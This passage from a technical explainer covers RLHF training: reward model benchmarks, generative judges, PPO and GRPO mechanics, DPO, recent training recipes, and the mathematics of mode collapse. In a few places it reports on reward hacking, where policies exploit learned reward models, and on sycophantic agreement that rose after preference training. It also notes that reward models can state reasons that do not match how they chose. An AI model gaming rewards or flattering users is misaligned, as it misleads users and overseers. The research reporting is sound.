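Malik and colleagues tested this for the two main uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

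In PPO training with 17 reward models, the link between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality was much weaker. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. The deciding factor was usually whether the reward model and the policy had started from the same model. The policy was Tulu 3, an open model derived from Llama 3.1. Reward models built on Meta's own Llama 3.1 chatbot worked badly with it, even though the chatbot and Tulu 3 descend from the same pretrained model. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

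Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They also found that a second pass over the training data, which Bai and colleagues had avoided, sometimes helped. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained with two passes.

The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-n is closer to the benchmark. In best-of-n, the reward model picks from a few answers written by an unchanged policy, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy. The sizes of the score gaps also matter in PPO, while the benchmark mostly checks which answer scores higher. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model did about equally well in best-of-n, but two of them quickly made the policy worse during PPO. A larger reward model, not people,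 judged the quality of the responses in that experiment.

When preferences differ between users, even the link with best-of-n results is uncertain. *Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and lower correlations for two older personalised benchmarks. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked only six reward models. With six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

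### Reward models that write out a judgement

The models described so far are *scalar* reward models, which output only a number. A *generative* reward model writes an assessment first and then gives a verdict, usually on which of two responses is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, trained one that works in four steps:

1. It lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as extra length.
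2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names a winner.

A developer can read this assessment to learn why a response lost, which they can't tell from a score alone. Writing the assessment takes computing time.

Early results were discouraging for reward models that write a justification before their verdict. Wang and colleagues trained one that scored 88.1% on RewardBench, below the 91.5% of their plain scalar model. Naming only the winner, without a justification, raised the score to 90.0%. *Think Twice* (2025) still found that models that wrote a critique first did not consistently beat scalar ones. Models trained to reason at length did beat them, but only above 14 billion parameters.

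By mid-2026, generative and scalar reward models performed about equally well. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, built a generative system that can consult checklists and run code while it judges. They compared it with the scalar Skywork model on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which tests how well a model judges difficult factual and reasoning answers.

| | Skill-RM (generative, 27 billion parameters) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar, 8 billion) |
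|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| RM-Bench | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 82.1 | 80.0 |

A written assessment may also fail to describe how the model reached its verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, tested this on HelpSteer3 comparisons, using reference judgements that a language model derived from the annotators' written feedback. They first trained a model to imitate example assessments, then applied reinforcement learning in different ways.

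| Training | Correct verdicts | Correct judgements on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Imitation, then rewards for the right verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Imitation, then rewards for the verdict and for the steps | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the verdicts but made the stated reasons worse. The reward model probably learned to pick a winner from cues such as length or style and then fill in criteria to match. To prevent this, the researchers had a second model judge each criterion separately, without seeing the verdict, and rewarded the first model for agreeing with it. They also used model rubrics to teach the reward model which criteria to consider. Both the verdicts and the reasons became more accurate.

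A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test does not necessarily train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges for creative writing with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some generated reasoning before choosing a winner, while others gave only the answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one experiment with 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at an Elo score of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training.

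The cause is uncertain, partly because the two kinds of judge differed in training as well as format. The Elo scores for the policies' stories also came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, with no human ratings. That model gave its verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared blind spots with the answer-only judges. A small follow-up with a different judging model was inconclusive. *RRC* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved when generative reward models spent more computation on each judgement, so reasoning can help in training under some conditions. Its method sets rewards by ranking responses, using a set of anchor responses for comparison.

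Scalar reward models remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, ends with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with a penalty for long responses. This training uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but none of its preference labels, because the Skywork model supplies all the scores.

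## Training experiments: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the policy already produces some of the time. If a pretrained model usually responds to a question about fracking with more questions, as can happen on a web forum, there are few good answers to reward and training is slow. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the policy to answer in the right format and to stop when the answer is complete.

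### Three starting points

Supervised fine-tuning normally lowers the quantity

loss = −Σ log policy(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

summed over the tokens of an example response, so the policy learns to give each of those tokens a high probability. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations that people had written. This teaches the policy directly what a good answer looks like, but someone has to write every example.

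Bai and colleagues used a form of context distillation that needs hardly any new writing. Half of the text that followed the assistant prompt came from the pretraining data and half from StackExchange, with each question recast as a user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model on the prompt and this text, and stored its 50 highest probabilities for each next token, plus the combined probability of all other tokens. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those 51 numbers without the prompt, over 350 million tokens. These records include the probabilities of alternative tokens, which a demonstration lacks because it gives only one right token at each position. The largest model was learning to imitate itself, and its loss soon became very low.

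Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) took a third approach in *Don't throw away your value model!* They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, so it imitated responses that had mostly come from Anthropic's models. Leaving out the harmlessness half avoided training on its preferred responses, many of which are themselves harmful, but it also left the policy with no examples of good refusals before reinforcement learning began.

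These three recipes also differ in their models, data and reward models, so their results don't show which starting point is best. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives more direct evidence of what supervised fine-tuning contributes, because the researchers tried skipping it. They applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational style. In this case, the model learned to solve problems without supervised fine-tuning but needed it to write clearly.

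### One PPO update

The reward model gives one score to a finished response, and PPO has to turn that score into an adjustment for every token. Liu and colleagues set out the calculation. First the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it, giving r. Each token then receives a small reward or penalty of its own:

reward_t = −λ log[policy(token t) / reference(token t)]

Each token receives a penalty based on the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This penalty is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. The last token also receives the reward r. Over the whole response, the logarithms add up to log[policy(y) / reference(y)], and averaging this sum over many sampled responses gives the KL divergence. The total penalty is therefore the same as in the background section's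 formula, but PPO can use the per-token values to locate where in the response the policy has drifted from the reference model.

The *return* for a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end:

G_t = reward_t + γ reward_(t+1) + γ² reward_(t+2) + …

The discount γ can make later rewards count for less. At γ = 1 the final score counts in full for every token. The *advantage* is the difference between this return and what the value model predicted before the policy chose the token:

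A_t = G_t − V_t

A positive advantage means the response was better than predicted, so PPO makes the token more likely. Suppose an answer about fracking had only three tokens and scored 2, with λ set to 0.1 to make the penalty visible.

| Token | Policy | Reference | Reward | Return | Predicted return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
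| injects | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.11 | 1.89 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| water | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.10 | −0.10 |

The first two tokens become more likely and the third slightly less likely. Liu and colleagues note that people usually truncate the sum, replacing the later rewards with the value model's next prediction. In the shortest version, the advantage is reward_t + V_(t+1) − V_t, which gives −0.12, 0.59 and −0.10 for the three tokens. Nearly all the credit goes to "injects", after which the predicted return rises from 1.40 to 2.10. This version assigns credit more precisely but depends more on the value model's accuracy.

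PPO then changes the policy to increase

min(ν_t A_t, clip(ν_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

averaged over tokens. Here ν_t is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and the clip function holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, "injects" starts at a probability of 0.60, and raising it beyond 0.72 brings no further gain. "Water" has a negative advantage, so lowering it from 0.30 brings no further gain below 0.24. Taking the minimum keeps the correction active if an update has moved a probability the wrong way. Liu and colleagues print the reference model's probability in the denominator of ν_t, but the usual choice, which *DeepSeek-R1* also follows, is the policy that generated the response.

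The last step trains the value model to reduce (V_t − G_t)², so its prediction before "injects" would move from 1.40 towards 1.89. Training can reuse the same batch of responses for several rounds of these updates. Clipping matters most in the later rounds, when the policy already differs from the one that generated the responses.

Bai and colleagues chose the following settings after trying a range of values:

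| Setting | Value in 2022 |
|---|---|
| KL coefficient, λ | 0.001 |
| Clipping, ε | 0.2 |
| Discount, γ | 1 |
| Bonus for keeping choices varied | None |
| Learning rate | 1% of the rate in pretraining |
| Rounds of updates per batch | 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment |
| Longest response | 128 tokens, or 32 in some tests |
| Prompts | 137,000 from the comparison data and 369,000 generated |

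More rounds per batch usually made training more stable. The researchers generated extra prompts by showing a language model about ten good human requests and having it write more. Policies learned about equally fast from human and generated prompts. A prompt could be a long conversation, but the policy generated only the next reply during training, so it never learned from how a user would react.

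### A small recipe in full

Liu and colleagues trained a chatbot on HH-RLHF, starting every network from LLaMA-7B. Their chatbot shows how the parts of RLHF work together at a scale many research groups can afford.

| Network | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pretrained LLaMA-7B | 1,320 steps on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons mixed together |
| Fine-tuned model | Pretrained LLaMA-7B | Three passes over the helpfulness data |
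| Policy | The fine-tuned model | 50 PPO steps |
| Value model | The reward model | The same 50 PPO steps |

The fine-tuned model also serves as the frozen reference, so PPO involves four networks of 7 billion parameters: the policy, reference, reward model and value model. Starting the value model from the reward model saves training, because the reward model can already score finished responses and the value model only has to learn to predict those scores from unfinished ones. The reward model is the only source of training for harmlessness in this recipe, so the policy can learn to refuse only if it sometimes refuses by chance and the reward model gives those refusals high scores.

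This run also used *reward whitening* and an *adaptive KL coefficient*. Reward whitening rescales the per-token rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the size of the updates steady. The adaptive KL coefficient raises or lowers λ during training to keep the divergence near a target. Both make the value model harder to reuse afterwards, because its predictions are on a scale that varied from batch to batch and the final value of λ is often lost.

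The paper gives no batch size or learning rate for the chatbot, so the number of responses in 50 steps is unknown. It also doesn't compare the chatbot before and after PPO. The results of a PPO recipe depend heavily on when the researchers stop, as a simpler experiment from the same paper shows. GPT-2 Large had to continue negative text in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Before PPO, 23% of its continuations were positive. The share rose to 52% after 100 steps, 76% after 500, and 86% after still longer training. The text also became less predictable to another language model, a sign of lower fluency, with perplexity rising from 3.50 before PPO to 4.12 after the longest run.

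### What crowdworkers preferred in 2022

Bai and colleagues compared two models at a time by showing workers one reply from each in the chat window. They discarded choices where the worker was unsure and fitted Elo scores to the rest. Workers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the context-distilled models that training started from, though by less than the reward model predicted. Even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest one improved, although nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward model came from responses by 52-billion-parameter models. Very roughly, the best policies did at least as well with a single sample as the context-distilled model did with best-of-64 sampling.

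To compare their models with people, the researchers also hired professional writers, separately from the crowdworkers, to write conversations in which an assistant behaves almost ideally. They then removed the writer's last reply and had the model write one. To avoid picking flattering examples, they sampled 17 responses and used the one with the median reward. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers about 57% of the time according to the paper's summary, or 56% in its detailed section.

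Bai and colleagues urged caution about this result. They considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions", few were adversarial, and the conversations often didn't resemble requests that would have much practical value. They expected a skilled human assistant working over chat to be considerably more useful than their models. Oddly, a model trained for helpfulness alone beat the writers only 51% of the time, even though workers rated it the more helpful of the two models in ordinary conversations. The researchers suspected that the writers' prompts were unlike those in ordinary use. The comparison also used the model's median response, which left out the worst answers that a user drawing one sample would sometimes get.

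Crowdworkers' preferences can miss factual errors. In one printed example, the model was asked where the word "gaol" comes from and traced it to Old French "gaolie" and Medieval Latin "gaolium", while the human writer gave "gayole" and "gabiola". The researchers thought most readers would need a reference book to find the model's mistakes. A crowdworker who didn't look the words up would have had no reason to mark the answer down.

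### Benchmarks before and after training

Bai and colleagues used standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion to test the worry that training for good behaviour makes models less capable, an effect known as the *alignment tax*. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF raised the average scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters and lowered those of the smaller ones. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. When the prompt included worked examples, the large models did about as well as they had before RLHF.

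Small models may have lost performance partly because they learned from comparisons between responses written by a much larger model. Ouyang and colleagues had mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to prevent such losses, but Bai and colleagues did not use this method.

Programming is a stronger test of whether the gains carry over, because the crowdworkers' conversations contained very little code. The researchers took models already fine-tuned on Python and gave them the usual RLHF training on conversation. On HumanEval, where a model completes short Python functions, large models again improved and small ones got worse. The largest model also solved more problems when it had up to 100 attempts at each. But prompting the original model with a few example conversations, some containing code, worked slightly better than RLHF. So RLHF probably made the model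 better at following instructions without improving its programming.

Training also improved honesty somewhat. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, larger models gained more. The gain closed a little less than half the gap between a model without this training and with no examples in its prompt, and the same kind of model with examples. Social bias changed less than tone. The trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but their associations between gender and occupation closely followed those of the underlying model. On the gender test, they resembled an ordinary language model sampled at a lower temperature.

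### Retraining on fresh comparisons

To make the reward model more accurate on good responses, Bai and colleagues used *iterated online training*. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added those comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this about once a week. In other work, "online" often means updating one model continuously.

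Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's responses, so comparisons collected from a single policy could all look alike. The researchers partly countered this by giving workers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

Workers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the earlier data. It had also had about 20% more comparisons, more rounds of updates per batch and a reward model that could read longer conversations. To remove those differences, the researchers ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness with two datasets of equal size:

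- about 44,000 comparisons from the base batch, all between responses from the context-distilled model;
- about 15,000 comparisons from each of the base, best-of-n and online batches.

They trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

More data and better settings therefore can't explain the whole improvement. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because only a third of the mixed data came from policies trained with reinforcement learning and another third from best-of-n sampling. It shows that comparisons between better responses are more useful. The researchers also thought their workers had probably improved during the project, which would favour the later batches. Either way, a fixed dataset such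 as HH-RLHF becomes less useful as policies improve, since even its best responses come from models from 2022.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is demanding to run, with four large networks and many settings. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It uses the fact that under a KL penalty the ideal policy's probabilities reveal the reward, up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The quantity β log[policy(y) / reference(y)] can therefore stand in for the reward model's score, with β in the role of λ. Putting it into the reward model's training loss gives

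loss = −log σ(β log[policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − β log[policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)])

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the chosen response while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. If β is 1, the same change lowers it to 0.22. With a larger β, the policy can therefore reach a given loss while moving less from the reference model. DPO is much simpler than PPO, but it learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas PPO scores responses from the current policy. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by collecting new pairs from a recent version of the policy, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did for the open model OLMo 2.

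### Group-based methods and verifiable rewards

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) keeps the sampling but removes the value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward takes the place of the value model's prediction. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the advantage of response i as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the method cannot credit one sentence over another. Developers accept this because it avoids training and storing another large network. The method keeps PPO's clipped objective but applies the KL penalty in the objective instead of in the reward.

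Suppose 16 responses to a mathematics problem each receive a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9. If eight are correct, each of those has an advantage of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to rare successes and rare failures. If all 16 are correct or all are incorrect, every reward equals the average, so the advantages provide no training signal.

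*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes several changes to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every training stage. The researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses, because this inflated the influence of questions that were too easy or too hard. They also discarded groups with identical rewards and sampled more prompts to fill the batch. Finally, they averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each response first, which removed a bias related to length.

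The limits on how far the policy may move have loosened since 2022. *DeepSeek-R1* used the same KL coefficient as Bai and colleagues, 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only how far the policy moved from that recent version. In its first reinforcement learning stage after fine-tuning, it set ε to 10. Clipping therefore took effect only after a token's probability had risen elevenfold, and it did not limit decreases. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty and reported neither instability nor over-optimisation. *WildTrace* (2026), which reran Olmo 3's training stages, kept clipping close to the 2022 value, at 0.2 for decreases and 0.272 for increases, with eight responses per prompt.

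Dropping the penalty is safer when the reward is hard to exploit. Much of the reward in both recipes is verifiable. Programs check mathematical answers, run code against tests, and check whether a response follows a required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that policies exploited them in long training runs. A policy can still exploit weak tests, but confident writing doesn't earn it reward for a wrong mathematical answer. The Olmo 3 result may therefore not carry over to training on a reward model of people's preferences.

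Most of the computing power in this kind of training goes to generating responses. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering averaged more than 10,000 tokens per response, whereas the 2022 work limited responses to 128. Ettinger and colleagues used 20 groups of processors to generate responses and eight to update the model.

### How the stages fit together now

Olmo 3's two main versions go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) summarises the training data for the 7-billion-parameter models. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other reasoning models, then trained on about 200,000 preference pairs with DPO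 and about 105,000 prompts with reinforcement learning. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was fine-tuned on a further 2.2 million examples, which came from a wider range of sources and didn't include reasoning.

Ettinger and colleagues tested what each stage contributed to the 7-billion-parameter Think model, using the average score on ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions:

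| Training stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from one evaluation run, so differences of less than a point may mean little. The full sequence still scored highest, and DPO and reinforcement learning each brought gains that the other had not. Reinforcement learning helped some skills far more than others. In the final 7-billion-parameter Think model, accuracy on one test of following precise instructions rose from 75.9% after DPO to 88.2%. Scores on three programming tests changed by less than two points, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 74.6% to 71.6%.

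Olmo 3 also used DPO with preference pairs that did not depend on human judgments. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B. Fine-tuning an early version of Think on the strong model's responses alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because it had already learned from better examples. Using the same responses as the preferred half of each pair raised the score to 72.9. The contrast between the strong and weak models' responses improved Think even though the strong model's responses were no longer good enough to imitate.

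DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After a first stage of fine-tuning, it used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then sampled many responses from the resulting model, kept the best, and assembled about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek went back to the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it on these examples. A second round of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. Lambert, in his book, calls DeepSeek's account the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model and notes that Alibaba and Xiaomi have followed similar recipes.

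That last round used the learned rewards for only the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without improving its responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that this kind of reward works only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

### Where human comparisons still enter

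In 2022, Anthropic trained its final reward model entirely on comparisons judged by people. DeepSeek instead trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. That model judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. Some of the prompts came from users who had agreed to share them, and according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, human annotators corrected some of the first fine-tuning examples.

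The preference data for Olmo 3 also come from models. The Instruct model was trained on about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of them as pairs of strong and weak responses and 10,000 as synthetic multi-turn conversations. GPT models judged the rest. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B scored ordinary chat responses from 0 to 1. People wrote many of the prompts but did not choose between the answers.

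In these two recipes, human preferences mostly influence training indirectly, through judge models that learned from human text and feedback. Direct human comparisons remain useful for training the reward models and judges, and NVIDIA collected HelpSteer3-Preference for that purpose. We can't tell from open recipes how much human comparison data companies with closed models still use.

Using models instead of people to produce preference data avoids errors by tired or careless crowdworkers, but it introduces preferences that nobody chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs of strong and weak models' responses produced more of this behaviour than training only on pairs that GPT models had judged.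 When the stronger model's response is always preferred, the policy also learns whatever else distinguishes that model, including a readiness to agree.

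## Mathematical results: what optimising a reward does to the range of responses

A policy trained with a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly could still give nearly the same answer every time. The training objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the reference model. Its best solution has an exact formula, so researchers can calculate how much variety in responses the objective leaves.

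### The best policy under a KL penalty

With β as the strength of the penalty (the λ of earlier sections), the objective for one prompt is

J = Σ policy(y) × r(y) − β × D_KL(policy ‖ reference)

and the policy that maximises it is

best(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β). It then divides each product by Z, the sum of the products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

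The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log[best(y) / reference(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference terms and leaves

J = β log Z − β × D_KL(policy ‖ best)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals *best*, so no other policy does as well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this identity. It means that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the policy to match one fixed distribution. If that distribution is narrow, successful training produces a narrow policy.

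### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose only two responses, A and B, are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and 60% of people prefer A. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The ideal policy then favours A by odds of exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to one, so A appears 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 they are 1.5^10, about 58 to one, so A appears 98% of the time.

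| People who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule. If a share p of raters prefers response y to the only alternative, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

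reference(y) × p^(1/β)

They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The result assumes that the reward model matches the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the optimum. For more than two responses, it also assumes that a single scale of scores can describe everyone's choices. In that case, p is the share of people who like y best.

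One of their examples is a question about how best to reduce income inequality, with imagined support of 55% for a higher minimum wage, 20% for education, 15% for a basic income and 10% for lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gave the four answers equal probability, the best policy at β = 0.1 would choose a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagreed, but the formula contains only p, so it treats all disagreement alike. If the minority made mistakes, sharpening the distribution works like a majority vote and removes their errors. Slocum and colleagues accept that this could apply to much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF. If people want different things, the same sharpening means the model almost never gives the responses the minority prefers.

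A small β also magnifies errors in the reward model. A 51% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04 points, so at β = 0.01 an error of that size would make one of two equally good responses appear 98% of the time. A difference this small could determine which of two synonyms the model uses.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts with separate strengths. One part, with strength α, rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The other, with strength β, penalises responses that are improbable under the reference model. The optimum then becomes reference(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). If α = 1 and the reference probabilities are equal, a 60% preference stays at 60% for any β. In their experiments, an α between β and 1 worked best, since quality began to fall when α was high.

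### Why the target has few modes

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask when the ideal policy gives every high-reward response a high probability. Their analysis assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the global optimum. For any two responses, Z cancels and

log[best(y₁) / best(y₂)] = log[reference(y₁) / reference(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂) / β

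If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their relative likelihood after optimisation depends only on the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, the value used in both the 2022 Anthropic work and DeepSeek-R1, a response whose reward is 0.1 points higher becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other.

If two responses earn the same reward, β drops out of the comparison and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. This is common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another, so does the ideal policy, and weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer proof relatively more likely.

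When two responses differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which becomes more likely. In one of the paper's simulations, the more familiar of two good outcomes had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, while the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely only when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that, the familiar outcome is more likely, and well below it, the rarer one gets almost all the probability. Keeping both therefore requires β to be within a narrow range, which would differ for another pair of responses.

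*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove a seemingly opposite result, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. Both results are correct, but a response with a probability of one in 10^43 will almost never be sampled.

Another explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises D_KL(policy ‖ target), the reverse direction. This heavily penalises a policy for producing responses that are improbable under the target, but barely penalises it for leaving out good ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation and recommends approximating the forward direction, D_KL(target ‖ policy), which penalises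 omissions.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. They point out that it holds when the policy is too simple to match the target, as when a single bell curve has to approximate two peaks. A flexible policy can match the target exactly, which makes the divergence zero in both directions. Language models are flexible, but training usually stops well before an exact match, so the direction of the divergence may still influence which responses disappear during training.

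Reversing the penalty itself, so that the objective subtracts β × D_KL(reference ‖ policy), produces a different optimum:

best(y) = β × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the 60% example at β = 0.1, the favoured response gets 89% instead of 98%. That is less extreme, but equally rewarded responses still keep their starting ratio.

### Best-of-n

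Best-of-n also changes the distribution of responses that users receive. If the policy produces responses A and B with probability 0.5 each and the scorer always ranks A higher, users see B only when all n samples are B. This happens with probability 0.5^n, or about 6% at n = 4 and 0.002% at n = 16.

Unlike the KL-regularised optimum, this result depends only on the ranking, so B disappears just as fast whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A.

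Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F₋(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the samples are independent and no two responses tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)^n − F₋(y)^n

If the top-scoring response has a 1% chance of appearing in one sample, best-of-n sampling returns it 15% of the time at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by at most n, so a very rare response stays rare however well it scores.

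Researchers often report how far best-of-n moves from the policy with the formula

D_KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model, rank responses by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of n samples has density n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average log of that density over the best-of-n distribution, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that no responses repeat or tie.

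Real responses are separate pieces of text with definite probabilities, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is then an upper bound. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has more than a one-in-a-million chance, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01. Long, open-ended answers can meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. In the two-response example the formula fails badly (figures are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms):

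| n | Chance of returning B | Exact divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 0.002% | 0.69 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ % | 0.69 | 3.17 | 4.16 |

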